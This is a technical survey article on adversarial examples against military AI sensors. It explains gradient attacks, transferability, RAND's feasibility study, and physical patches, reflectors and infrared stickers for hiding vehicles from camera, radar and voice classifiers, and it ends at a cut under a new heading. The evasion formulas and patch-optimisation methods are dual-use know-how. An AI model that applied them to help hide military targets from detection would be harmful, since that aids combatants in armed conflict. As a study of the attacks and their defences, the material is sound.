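# Adversarial examples against military AI

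## What a decision boundary is and how an opponent can cross it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually by calculation on a model, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The input can be a photograph, a radar image, a sound recording or a computer file. Much of the early work dealt with spam filters and virus scanners. Armed forces have begun to use machine-learning software to find vehicles in drone footage, follow movement on the ground and match faces, and an enemy would benefit from making it fail.

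NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes such attacks as evasion, in which the opponent changes only the inputs to a finished model. In poisoning, by contrast, the opponent corrupts the training data or the model itself. Waltzman and Szayna of the research organisation RAND pointed out in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (2019) that an opponent can deceive a learning system without breaking into it, by putting the right thing in front of it, and that the teams that respond to ordinary computer intrusions have little experience of this.

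### From image to score to answer

A digital image reaches a model as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The model multiplies these numbers by weights, adds them up and passes the sums through simple functions, repeating this over many layers to produce a score for each possible label. During training, software adjusts the weights until the model's scores on labelled examples fit the labels. A detector, the kind of model that matters most in the military cases, finds objects in an image and gives each one a box and a confidence score.

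To turn a score into an answer, someone has to choose a threshold. The system reports a vehicle when the score is above it and nothing when the score is below it. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that Biggio, Corona and colleagues posted online in 2017, writes the score as a function *g(x)* of the input *x* and puts the threshold at zero. Inputs with *g(x)* below zero fall into one class and all others into the second. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer changes.

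Every possible image can be pictured as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the image has numbers. The decision boundary is a surface running through that space, and the model's weights determine where it lies. According to NIST, most models that classify things learn only a boundary. Such a model has no separate information about what a tank is for or how one is built that it could use to check a doubtful answer. If an opponent can move the image of a real tank across the boundary, the system fails to report the tank, which is a false negative.

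### A worked example

A linear detector, the simplest kind, multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose one has 1,000 inputs, and each weight is either +0.05 or −0.05. An unaltered picture of a vehicle scores +2, which is above the threshold of zero, so the detector reports the vehicle.

An opponent who knows the weights subtracts 0.1 from every input with a positive weight and adds 0.1 to every input with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, but together the 1,000 changes lower it by 5. The score drops from +2 to −3, and the vehicle no longer appears in the report. A change of just over 0.04 per input would have been enough to bring the score below zero.

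Now suppose a coin toss, rather than a calculation, decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.1. Each change still moves the score by 0.005, but about half push it up and half push it down, so most of the effect cancels. The total shift is typically about 0.16 (one standard deviation, or 0.005 × √1,000). Hiding the vehicle would take a shift of more than twelve standard deviations, which practically never happens by chance.

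*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general form. If *ε* is the change to each input, *m* the average size of a weight and *n* the number of inputs, the calculated change moves the score by *εmn*. The effect of the random change grows only with the square root of *n*, so the calculated change moves the score √*n* times as far. That is about 32 times in the example, and about 388 times for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which holds 150,528 numbers. An opponent can therefore change each pixel less when the image has more pixels.

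This is why ordinary testing can miss the weakness altogether. Rain, dust and sensor noise resemble the coin tosses, and a detector may keep working despite them for years. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared random noise with computed changes on images of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable to a person, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Computed changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

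An opponent does better to go well past the boundary because, as Biggio and colleagues observe, the defender can easily catch an input that only just crosses it by shifting the threshold slightly. In the example, if the defender sets the threshold at −0.5, an input with a score of −3 still evades detection, but one with a score of −0.01 does not. The defender could catch both by setting the threshold at −3.5, but would then get many more false alarms.

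### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network has no single fixed weight for each pixel, because its layers apply nonlinear functions to the sums that produce the score. For small changes to a given image, the gradient can serve as a substitute. It gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the model's error would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training software computes gradients to adjust the weights, and an attacker uses the same computation to adjust the image instead.

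Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a recipe that takes one step:

*x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))*

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, *θ* the model's weights and *J* the error that training reduces. The formula uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel by the same small amount *ε* in the direction that raises the error. This is the same method as in the worked example, with the gradient in place of the weights. On handwritten digits, with *ε* at 0.25, one small network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images and was on average 97.6% confident in its mistakes.

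These are historical results on networks that are tiny by present standards. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, is at best incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind it and found that an image and its altered version lie in different linear regions of the network, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. The attack still works, and later attackers handle the bends by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each.

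The weakness still exists. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) analyzes it mathematically for convolutional networks, which have long been standard in image recognition. In benchmarks from the same year, attacks still succeed nearly 100% of the time when the attacker has a copy of the model.

### What the opponent knows, and why attacks transfer

Everything so far assumes a white-box attack, in which the opponent has the target model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the opponent has no access to the inside of the model. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) adds a grey-box attack, in which the opponent has partial information, such as the design of the network or similar training data. RAND has measured how much such knowledge helps an attacker against military targets.

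Some black-box attacks work by sending the model thousands of trial images and recording its outputs. An army can seldom do this with an enemy's drone unless it has captured one. Otherwise, it has to compute the attack on a substitute model and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that it also succeeds against the drone's model. Biggio and colleagues described the procedure in 2013. The attacker collects data similar to the target's training data, trains a substitute on them, and runs the gradient attack on it. If the attacker can query the target a few times, the target's outputs are the best labels for training the substitute.

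They also found that gradient steps can carry the input into regions with no training data, where the substitute's scores are a poor guide to the target's. To counter this, they added a term that pulls the altered input towards known examples of the class it should pass for. This makes the attack more likely to succeed but requires larger changes to the input.

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how often transfer succeeds by running more than a hundred published attacks under equal conditions. They computed the attacks on ResNet-50, a widely used network, using 1,000 images and changing each pixel by at most 16 steps out of 255, then tested the altered images on other models. The table gives the percentage of altered images that each model misclassified.

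| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| The same in ten small steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| GRA, a later method for better transfer | 97.5 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 46.3 |

The ten-step attack is almost perfect against the model it was computed on, but worse than the one-step attack against every other model here, because it is fitted to the peculiarities of one network. GRA does much better, but is still only half as effective against ViT, a vision transformer with a quite different design. These figures somewhat overstate the attacker's success, since any wrong answer counted and the changes were made directly to the image file, with no camera in between.

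Szegedy and colleagues were surprised to find in 2013 that adversarial examples computed for one small network also caused errors in networks with other designs, and in networks trained on a separate half of the data, at rates between 2% and 87% depending on the pair. This transfer should not occur if each model's boundary were an accident of its training.

The best-known explanation is that different models learn the same patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that images contain faint patterns, unnoticed by people, that predict the right label but can be reversed by a small change. Training rewards a model for using any pattern that works, so models trained on similar images come to depend on similar faint patterns, and an attack that reverses those patterns works on all the models.

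In their main experiment, they altered each training image slightly so that a standard model classified it as something else, then labelled it with that wrong class. To a person, the collection looked entirely mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats, for example. Yet a new model trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of normal test images in a ten-class task, where guessing would give 10%. The faint patterns must therefore carry real information. Attacks also transferred most often to the network designs that learned most from this collection, as the explanation predicts.

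Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, identify overlap between the concepts a network represents as a cause of adversarial vulnerability. A model usually has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the concepts overlap, and changing one also changes others. Models that learn from similar data arrange the overlaps in similar ways. In artificial tasks where the researchers could control the arrangement, the share of attacks on one model that also worked on another rose from 5% to 98% as the two models' arrangements became more similar.

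Both accounts imply that attacks should fail to transfer between models that learned differently, and there is evidence for this. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compared networks trained on labels with networks trained by other methods, such as learning which images resemble one another, and found that attacks hardly transferred between them. This also counts against Ilyas and colleagues, since the faint patterns turned out to be useful only within one style of training. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes the extreme case, in which two models use entirely separate parts of the input and an attack on one does not affect the other. A camera and a radar aimed at the same vehicle come fairly close to this case.

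The origin of the target model therefore matters to a military opponent. If the detector is a public model with some extra training, a substitute is easy to find. If the defender trained it in an unusual way on secret sensor data, the opponent has much less information to work from.

### When the alteration must be physical

An opponent in the field can change the vehicle but not the enemy's image file. A printed or painted change reaches the model through sunlight, air, a lens and a sensor, at an angle and distance that the drone's operator chooses. Early computed adversarial examples often stopped working after a slight change of viewpoint, which for a few years gave some researchers reason to think that practical systems were safe.

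*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced Expectation Over Transformation, a method that optimises a pattern over many simulated views at once so that it keeps working as conditions change. The attacker chooses a range of conditions, and a program draws a random batch from that range and renders the object under each. For each rendering, the program computes how the surface pattern should change to raise the score of the wrong class, then adjusts the pattern by the average of those changes. It repeats this with new conditions until the pattern works across the range. A penalty for visible departure from the original surface keeps the object recognisable to people.

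For their physical test, they allowed for any rotation of the object, brightness from half to double, camera noise, and errors of up to 30% in the strength of each printed colour, because 3D colour printing turned out to be quite inaccurate. They printed a turtle with a pattern computed to make the classifier label it "rifle", then walked round it and took 100 photographs. The classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82 photographs, "turtle" in 2, and something else in 16. A baseball patterned to be labelled "espresso" succeeded in 59 photographs out of 100. The classifier had labelled plain versions of both objects correctly every time.

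The turtle has become the standard illustration of the problem, but the attack was white-box, on a public classifier. The simulated camera distance varied by only a fifth, and Athalye and colleagues give no guarantee for conditions outside the chosen range. They report that a wider range generally requires a larger change to the surface. A pattern for a truck would have to work from several altitudes and despite low sun, haze and mud, so it would probably have to be bold, and a human analyst may notice it. Other researchers used the method early on to make an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that an attacker can add to almost any scene. The later trials on aircraft and vehicles also use patches.

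### Computed examples, improvised disguises and decoys

Press reports and some military writing tend to call every trick against a machine an adversarial attack. This section distinguishes three kinds of trick because they require different knowledge from the opponent and call for different responses.

An opponent can compute an adversarial example, such as a pattern on a vehicle, by running an optimisation on the target model or a substitute. This takes data, computers and some idea of what model the other side runs, but it lets the opponent estimate the effect before deploying the vehicle. Retraining the target model may move the decision boundary and make the pattern ineffective.

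An improvised disguise is a change made by guesswork or trial to confuse a machine, such as stripes of paint or odd objects laid on a wing. It can work because models often fail on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data. Waltzman and Szayna mention an experiment in which rotating a revolver to an unfamiliar angle was enough to make a vision system label it a mousetrap. But as the worked example shows, a change that isn't aimed at the decision boundary may do very little, even when it looks dramatic, and the improviser usually can't find out whether it worked. If the disguise does succeed, the defender can photograph it and add the images to the training data.

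A decoy is an object or signal meant to be mistaken for a real target, such as an inflatable tank. A model fooled by a decoy may be working as its designers intended, since the decoy shares the target's features. Decoys typically cause false alarms, whereas the other two methods aim to cause misses, and decoys often fool people as well. Waltzman and Szayna open with a story in which an enemy uses grenade flashes to imitate cannon fire, and a US tank brigade fires on its own side. They based the story on a real event in which the tanks had no computer vision.

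### From the first papers to the defence studies

Attacks on learning software are older than modern image recognition. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, is subtitled "Ten Years After the Rise of Adversarial Machine Learning". The first targets were spam filters that used simple linear models. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues extended gradient attacks to non-linear models and tested them on malicious PDF files. In December of that year Szegedy and colleagues reported that deep image networks were also vulnerable and introduced the name "adversarial examples". The fast gradient sign method followed a year later and needed so little computation that anyone could try it.

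The turtle brought the subject to a wider audience. In *Military artificial intelligence can be easily and dangerously fooled* (2019), MIT Technology Review used the turtle to ask whether tanks and planes might hide from satellites and drones that rely on AI. Its military example was Project Maven, a US programme to automatically identify objects in aerial imagery. Athalye told the magazine that hardly anyone he had asked in industry was worried. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had announced a programme on the problem that August.

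Defence studies had started on a small scale by then, and Chen lists several in *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field*. In 2018 Tomsett and colleagues, with support from the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence, examined what the weakness might mean for coalition operations. In 2019 the same laboratory took part in a project that, by Chen's account, used stickers to stop common detectors from identifying vehicles in urban and forest settings. In 2021 Haifeng Li and colleagues caused networks to misread tanks in radar images. They overlaid their changes on existing radar images, so the study does not show whether anyone could build the effect into a real tank.

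Chen, who works at the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment, then ran a wargame in commercial simulation software. Without adversarial examples, an attack on an airfield took about 6 minutes and the attacker lost no aircraft. With them, the attack took about 31 minutes and failed, and the attacker lost four aircraft. Chen represented the adversarial examples by setting the airfield's detectability to a random value between 0.1 and 0.9, where 1 meant certain detection. Chen was therefore exploring what would follow if such attacks worked, and the results are not evidence of whether they do.

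### Who controls the ground

Someone has to compute the pattern and put it in the right place, and few people in civilian life have a motive to do so. In an essay for IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks, then at Carnegie Mellon University, grants that developers of ordinary products might hope that nobody will set out to deceive them. For defence systems, he thinks that hope is "almost certainly unwarranted".

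He argues that armed forces most want to use AI and robots where an enemy is best able to deceive the machines. They appeal most in areas that the enemy holds or contests, because those areas are the most dangerous for soldiers. The danger comes largely from the enemy's control of the surroundings. An adversarial attack requires that same control, which lets the enemy decide what stands in front of the sensor and take its time preparing it.

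Danks expects people to catch many such errors where they can see the image themselves. He worries more about intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the gathering and reading of sensor data for commanders, because there is too much data for people to check and some sensors may not keep the original image.

The argument is sound on motive and opportunity, for decoys and improvised disguises as much as for computed patterns, but it is weaker on knowledge. An army that holds a village can paint every roof in it without knowing the weights of the model in the drone overhead, or even whether the drone carries one. The army can watch which vehicles the enemy strikes and which it leaves alone, but this feedback is slow and unreliable because a drone may pass over a truck for many reasons. Unless the army captures the software, it has to compute its patterns on a substitute model. Wang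 and colleagues found that such patterns transfer at uneven rates, and paint, weather and distance reduce their effectiveness further.

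## RAND's study of how much an attacker needs to know

An army may know something about its enemy's software without ever having captured it. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) tested how much such partial knowledge helps an attacker. They did the research at RAND for the Office of the US Secretary of Defense and finished it in August 2021, more than a year before publication.

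The scenario is set in an imagined near future. The US side, Blue, is looking for a valuable asset that belongs to an enemy, Red. Blue's sensors collect more camera images, radar images and intercepted radio traffic than its analysts can review. AI software therefore searches each feed, another program compares the findings, and people check whatever the software reports. Red wants the software to report nothing, so that nobody checks the data that could reveal the asset.

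Red has to do this from outside, by changing what the sensors pick up. Altering the images inside Blue's computers would take a cyberattack, and an intruder with that access could do much more damage than fooling a classifier would. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) also says that for someone with access to the computers, an ordinary cyberattack on the AI is often more practical than a mathematical one.

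### Five levels of knowledge

For the knowledge experiment, Zhang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten categories such as cars, dogs and ships. A small convolutional network served as Blue's model and classified 73% of clean images correctly. Red attacked it with the fast gradient sign method and could change every pixel in the image file. Red computed the changes on a substitute model in all but the white-box case. The team assumed that Red guessed wrong about anything it did not know.

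| What Red knew about Blue's model | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights (white box) | 65 | 8 |
| Training data and network design, but not the weights | 63 | 10 |
| Training data only | 57 | 16 |
| Network design only | 58 | 15 |
| None of these (black box) | 55 | 18 |

The two best-informed attackers left Blue's model no better than random guessing, which would score 10% with ten classes. The attacker with no knowledge did nearly as well, losing only 10 of the 65 points Red achieved with complete knowledge.

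The RAND team advises the Pentagon to protect model weights and training data first, but the table gives that ranking little support. An attacker who already had everything else gained only two points from the weights, and knowing the design alone helped one point more than knowing the data alone. Differences this small, measured on one small network, may well be due to chance.

To check whether the black-box result was a quirk of the set-up, the team repeated the experiment after heavily blurring the images used to train Red's substitute model. The blur represented a Red that uses a different camera or resolution. Blue's accuracy under attack rose from 18% to 20%, so the poorer training data made Red's attack slightly less effective.

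Several features of the test made the attack easier for Red. Zhang and colleagues suggest in a note that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that Red's substitute may have closely resembled Blue's model. An army would have to build its substitute from its own pictures of its own vehicles, without knowing the height, season or sensor the enemy used for its pictures. Red's wrong guess about the design was also close, a network with 32 hidden layers where Blue's had 64. (Zhang and colleagues call the model a three-layer network in another note, so these numbers may describe the width of the layers.) A very different design, such as the vision transformer in Wang and colleagues' tests, would probably have resisted the attack better. Red's changes also reached Blue's model directly, without being affected by a camera, weather or distance.

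On the other hand, Red used an old attack, and later attacks transfer better. The team also did not report the size of the pixel changes, so its percentages are hard to compare with those from other studies. The team presents the test as a demonstration that an attacker's knowledge can matter, and recommends that the Pentagon repeat it on the models the military uses.

### Spare models and scrambled pixels

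Suppose Blue learns that Red has stolen its model. The obvious response is to switch to another, and the RAND team tested a version of this that they call shelved models. Blue divides its training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, puts one into service and keeps the rest on the shelf. After a theft it discards the stolen model and brings out a spare. Red's white-box attack then becomes a black-box attack, since Red computed it on a model that Blue no longer runs. (Blue uses one model at a time here, which is different from choosing among several at random for each image.)

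The drawback of shelving is that each model learns from less data. Under the black-box attack, a single model trained on all the data kept 18% accuracy, as in the table, while three models trained on a third of the data each kept only 10–12%. The full model's accuracy falls to 8% when Red holds its weights, so swapping in a shelved model after a theft would gain Blue two to four points. Until then, Blue would be running a model six to eight points less accurate under attack than one trained on all the data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that shelving may make sense only when theft is very likely.

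Splitting the data among the spare models makes them differ, but it also makes them weak. Training every spare on all the data instead would fail against an attacker who had stolen the model in use. After Blue switched to a spare, the attacker would still have a model with the same design and training data, though with different weights. The second row of the table tests an attacker who has Blue's data and design but not its weights, and that attack still took away 63 points.

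The team also tried scrambling the pixels of each image in a secret order before the image went into the model. This made Red's attacks much less effective, regardless of how much Red knew. It also lowered Blue's accuracy by 20%, because a convolutional network relies on patterns among neighbouring pixels, which scrambling breaks up.

### Radar

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from the echoes that a moving radar collects along its path. It works at night and in bad weather, but people need special training to read the images, so armies have a strong reason to automate the work. A printed pattern does not work against such a radar. Red has to send energy back to it, most cheaply with a corner reflector, a metal shape with three faces at right angles that returns radar pulses towards their source and appears in the image as a bright spot.

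Zhang and colleagues trained a detector to find and name ten types of military vehicle in radar scenes, then added the simulated echo of a one-foot-wide reflector to the images. They scored the detector by mean average precision, which measures how well it finds and correctly names objects on a scale from 0 to 100. The detector scored 57 on unaltered scenes and 32 with a reflector at the centre of each vehicle. Reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect. After the team retrained the detector on vehicles with reflectors, it scored 56.

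They therefore call reflectors a poor choice for Red. Blue can retrain its model, and the bright spots may prompt Blue to send a camera or have a person look. But putting a reflector in the middle of a vehicle takes no knowledge of the model, so this was closer to an improvised disguise than to an adversarial example. The team did try to calculate the best positions for three reflectors, but their search method kept getting stuck, so they tried every position on a handful of images instead.

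Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, have since done the calculation properly, though also only in simulation. They placed four reflectors on and around a vehicle, each facing a different quarter of the compass so that one is always visible to the radar. A search program then adjusted the positions and angles to fool a classifier that was 99.6% accurate on clean images. The classifier then misclassified 69.1% of the images it had previously recognised. Reflectors at random positions, with the same all-round coverage, fooled it 7.4% of the time. Eight calculated reflectors raised the rate to 82.2%, and an attacker who knew the radar's exact viewing angle could reach 99.2%. Patterns computed on this classifier also fooled another network, AlexNet, 76.9% of the time, although transfer between most other pairs of networks was less successful.

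So calculation matters a great deal in radar, which RAND's experiment could not show. It is less clear that Red could do the calculation and apply it in practice. Lemeire and colleagues assume that Red knows the radar's specifications and can place each reflector precisely, and their simulation leaves out radar shadows and echoes that bounce between vehicle and reflector. If the vehicle moves relative to its surroundings, someone may have to remount the reflectors. Their classifier chose only among vehicle types, so a success could mean that it mistook one vehicle for another, which would not hide the vehicle from Blue. Lemeire and colleagues found no end-to-end test with a real aircraft in the literature.

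The two teams disagree about conspicuousness. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) supports RAND, arguing that radar images contain so little detail that an effective attack often needs stronger, more visible changes than an attack on a photograph would. Lemeire and colleagues argue, in effect, that subtlety matters less in radar because people find the images hard to read. That helps Red only if nobody checks odd bright spots, and in RAND's scenario Blue can find those with simple non-AI software.

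Red could also transmit false echoes. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) computed a pattern that dims parts of a ship's radar image. Computed with full knowledge of the detector, the pattern raised the share of ships missed from 4% to 41% and caused about one false alarm per image. They made the changes in the image file and only suggest that a jammer could produce them. RAND's objection to false echoes is that a transmitter able to alter a radar image could fool people as well as software, so an army that had one would have no reason to settle for noise that fools only the AI. The army would also need to track the radar very accurately.

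### Voices on the radio

For the third kind of sensor, the RAND team imagined that Blue intercepts Red's voice messages and uses software to identify the speaker. Red may distort the message as long as its own listener can still understand it. The team compared a computed attack with three crude ones on recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers.

| Treatment of the recording | Speakers identified correctly (%) |
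|---|---|
| None | 82 |
| Lower volume | 75 |
| Carlini-Wagner attack (computed) | 70 |
| Added static | 56 |
| Lower sampling rate | 32 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack adds noise too faint for a person to notice. Reducing the sampling rate (the number of measurements per second in a digital recording) by a tenth was also inaudible, but it did far more damage than the noise. The team take this as evidence that simple manipulation beats adversarial attacks.

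The comparison was not quite fair, because the Carlini-Wagner attack is a white-box attack on software that turns speech into text, and the team ran it against software that identifies speakers. Against speech-to-text software, it worked every time. The team altered a recording of "we plan on retreating" so that the software transcribed it as "continue forward", and a listener could not hear the change. A better argument against the attack is that it failed when the team played the altered recording into a microphone and sent it by radio, because the added noise destroyed the effect. In a separate test with a cheap radio, though, even unaltered speech arrived too noisy for the software to transcribe, so Red might not need an attack on such a link.

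Blue can counter the crude methods by training on recordings at many sampling rates. Simple statistics separated the slowed, quietened and noisy recordings from normal ones, but the computed attack was much harder to detect. The team also mention FAKEBOB, a 2021 attack that needs only the target's responses to queries. It succeeded 70–100% of the time when played through the air, mostly in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. The team thought that attacks on speech software might be approaching practical use, and were more worried about them than about attacks on cameras or radar.

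### What it takes to fool several sensors

RAND's main hope for defence is sensor fusion, which means combining the findings of several kinds of sensor before deciding what is there. A pattern on a roof may fool a camera, but it does not affect radar or intercepted radio traffic. The team based its argument on the design of the sensors and on an accident, and did not measure how much fusion helps.

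In March 2018 a test car with Uber's self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to the US accident investigators, the software reclassified her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. The crash did not involve an attack, but Zhang and colleagues use it to show that several sensors can fail together, and that a majority vote among them may then fail too. They recommend that fusion software keep a running record of each object and match new detections to it even when the label changes.

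How much Red gains by defeating one sensor depends on the rule Blue uses to combine them. Suppose, hypothetically, that Blue has a camera and two other sensors, each of which independently finds the asset 80% of the time, and Red blinds the camera completely. If Blue acts when any one sensor finds the asset, detection falls only from 99% to 96%, and Red would have to defeat all three sensors to hide. If Blue acts only when at least two sensors find it, detection falls from 90% to 64%, and Red can hide by defeating two. However, the first rule produces more false alarms. If each sensor independently gives a false alarm in 5% of empty scenes, Blue's analysts would have to check 14% of those scenes under the first rule and less than 1% under the second.

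The RAND team wrote that adversarial attacks were limited to one kind of sensor, but this is out of date for visible and infrared cameras. An infrared camera records the heat that a surface gives off, which depends on its temperature and on its emissivity, a measure of how readily the material radiates. Differences in either can form a pattern in the image. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024) reports that aluminium stickers on two real Mercedes cars hid them from an infrared detector 91.49% of the time, compared with 6.21% for randomly shaped stickers.

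*CDUPatch* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) attacked colour and thermal cameras with a single print. Dark and light colours heat up differently in the sun, so a colour print also makes a heat pattern. The team, mostly from the Chinese Academy of Military Science, trained a small network to predict the heat pattern from the colours and optimised the print for both cameras at once. On drone images of vehicles, the print succeeded 58–70% of the time when the team knew the detector and 45–57% when they computed the print on a different one. They then put the print on a car roof, on a foam board 1.2 metres square, and flew drones over it. It worked at distances of about 10 to 100 metres, provided the car was turned no more than about 50 or 60 degrees from the camera.

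Sunlight and wind change this kind of heat pattern. *MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by combining materials of different emissivity, such as aluminium and ceramic, whose contrast should last as the air warms or cools. The paper reports success rates of 64–82% with knowledge of the detector and 36–63% without it, all in simulation.

Detectors that fuse the visible and infrared images more closely are harder to fool. Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, tested the method of Long and colleagues against a detector that matches visible and infrared evidence at each position. The method succeeded only 24–55% of the time, depending on the image collection. Their own attack reached 57–66% by also shifting the vehicle's infrared image slightly away from its visible image, so that the detector could no longer pair them. But they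 made this shift in the image file, and it is not obvious how anyone would do the same with a real truck.

The discussion above concerns two cameras that look at the same surface. To defeat RAND's three sensors, Red would need a pattern for the camera, reflectors or a jammer for the radar, and disguised voices or silence on the radio, all working at the same time. These measures can also undermine each other, since a bright spot on the radar gives the defender a good reason to send a camera.

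### Is the risk smaller than the research implies?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, mainly because such attacks require too much knowledge and there is often no practical way to deliver them. They add that cheaper methods often work better.

The first reason is hard to reconcile with RAND's own experiment. Red cut Blue's accuracy from 73% to 18% without knowing the weights, data or design, and RAND considers that enough to disrupt Blue's operations. CIFAR-10 may have made it too easy to build a substitute model, but then the experiment is weak evidence about real targets in either direction, and the claim about knowledge rests on judgement. The drone results of Long and colleagues also suggest that an attack can work even when the attacker guesses the wrong detector, though all their detectors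 were trained on the same images, an advantage Red might not have.

The second reason is much stronger. The voice attack failed over the radio, and in a desert trial the team's printed patches stopped working once the drone was more than about 100 feet up. The team also calculates that, at 30 frames a second, Blue would still identify a vehicle once every 3.3 seconds even if an attack succeeded in 99% of video frames. This assumes that errors in successive frames are unrelated. But successive frames look much alike, so a pattern that fools one will probably fool many after it, and the gaps between identifications could be much longer.

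Simpler tricks give Red a reason to skip calculating adversarial examples, but they still threaten Blue. A system that loses most of its accuracy when someone lowers the sampling rate by a tenth is vulnerable whether or not the attack counts as adversarial.

The study also left out decoys, because of limited time and money and the sponsor's preference. This is a large gap because people in the scenario check everything that Blue's software reports, so Red could swamp them with false targets until they stop trusting the software. The study's finding of low risk therefore covers only half of what Red might try, though the team points out that decoys would at least give Blue examples to train on.

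### How fast each side can adapt

Zhang and colleagues compare the contest to the radio and radar war of 1939–45, in which each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's equipment and speed of response counted for a great deal. They divide Blue's response into three stages:

- Noticing the attack takes a highly variable time, which depends on luck, on how often people spot-check the software and on statistical alerts.
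- Developing a software patch or a new procedure takes days to weeks.
- Putting it into use takes hours for software and weeks for training people.

The RAND researchers give no such timetable for Red, but they doubt it would keep repainting a pattern the size of a football field if Blue could spot each new one within a few days.

The first stage is the weak point, because a successful attack of this kind gives Blue no sign that it happened. To find one, someone has to look at images in which the software found no target, and Blue automated the work because it lacks the people to do that. Once Blue has examples, the team expect that updating the model will often be trivial, as it was with the reflectors. Newer attacks may be harder to train against. After Zhu and colleagues used adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images with correct labels, their attack still succeeded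 52% of the time, down from 78%.

Red may not always need paint either. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), from China's National University of Defense Technology, describes a panel of 24 cells with electrically controlled emissivity, which can show an infrared camera one pattern in woodland and another in a city. Against software that detects people, fixed patterns succeeded in 77% of physical tests on average, and switching between patterns raised the rate to as much as 92%. Such a panel could change its pattern between drone flights. But each pattern is calculated on a model, and after Blue retrains, Red has to find out whether the old patterns still work.

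## Printed patches tested against aircraft and vehicle detectors

RAND's low estimate of the risk relies on a desert trial in which printed patches failed. In 2021, however, a group at the University of Adelaide filmed real cars from above with printed patches on their roofs, which lowered the detector's confidence in some of the cars by as much as 80%. Both groups used sheets of paper about a metre across and had full copies of the detectors they attacked. Much of the difference in results comes from how they computed the patches and how large the patches appeared in the images.

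### Computing a patch

An attacker computes a patch by adjusting its pixels while leaving the detector unchanged. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (the Adelaide study), Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) start with a rectangle of random colours and use software to paste it onto every car in several hundred photographs. They run the detector on each photograph and take the highest confidence score in it. A program then uses the gradient of this score to change the colour of every pixel in the patch slightly, so that the score falls. Once that car's score drops below another car's, the next step works on the other car.

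As in the turtle experiment, the program randomly varies the conditions. Before each pasting, it changes the patch's size, angle, brightness and contrast, and adds some noise.

Without further limits, the program may choose colours that a printer cannot reproduce, or speckle too fine for a camera to resolve. Du and colleagues therefore minimise a sum of three terms:

*L(P) = max(S) + δ · NPS(P) + γ · TV(P)*

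*P* is the patch and *S* is the set of confidence scores in the patched photograph. *NPS*, the non-printability score, is the sum of the distances between each pixel's colour and the nearest printable colour. *TV*, the total variation, is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is high for speckle and low for broad blotches. The constants *δ* and *γ*, here 0.01 and 2.5, weight the two penalties.

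The smoothness penalty matters even in purely digital tests. In one such test, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) varied *γ* for patches placed around cars. The patches lowered the detector's confidence by an average of 33% with no penalty, 81% with *γ* at 1, and 47% with *γ* at 40, which left the patch almost a single colour. Fine speckle probably does badly because the software averages it away when shrinking the patch to fit a small car.

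### Aircraft in satellite images

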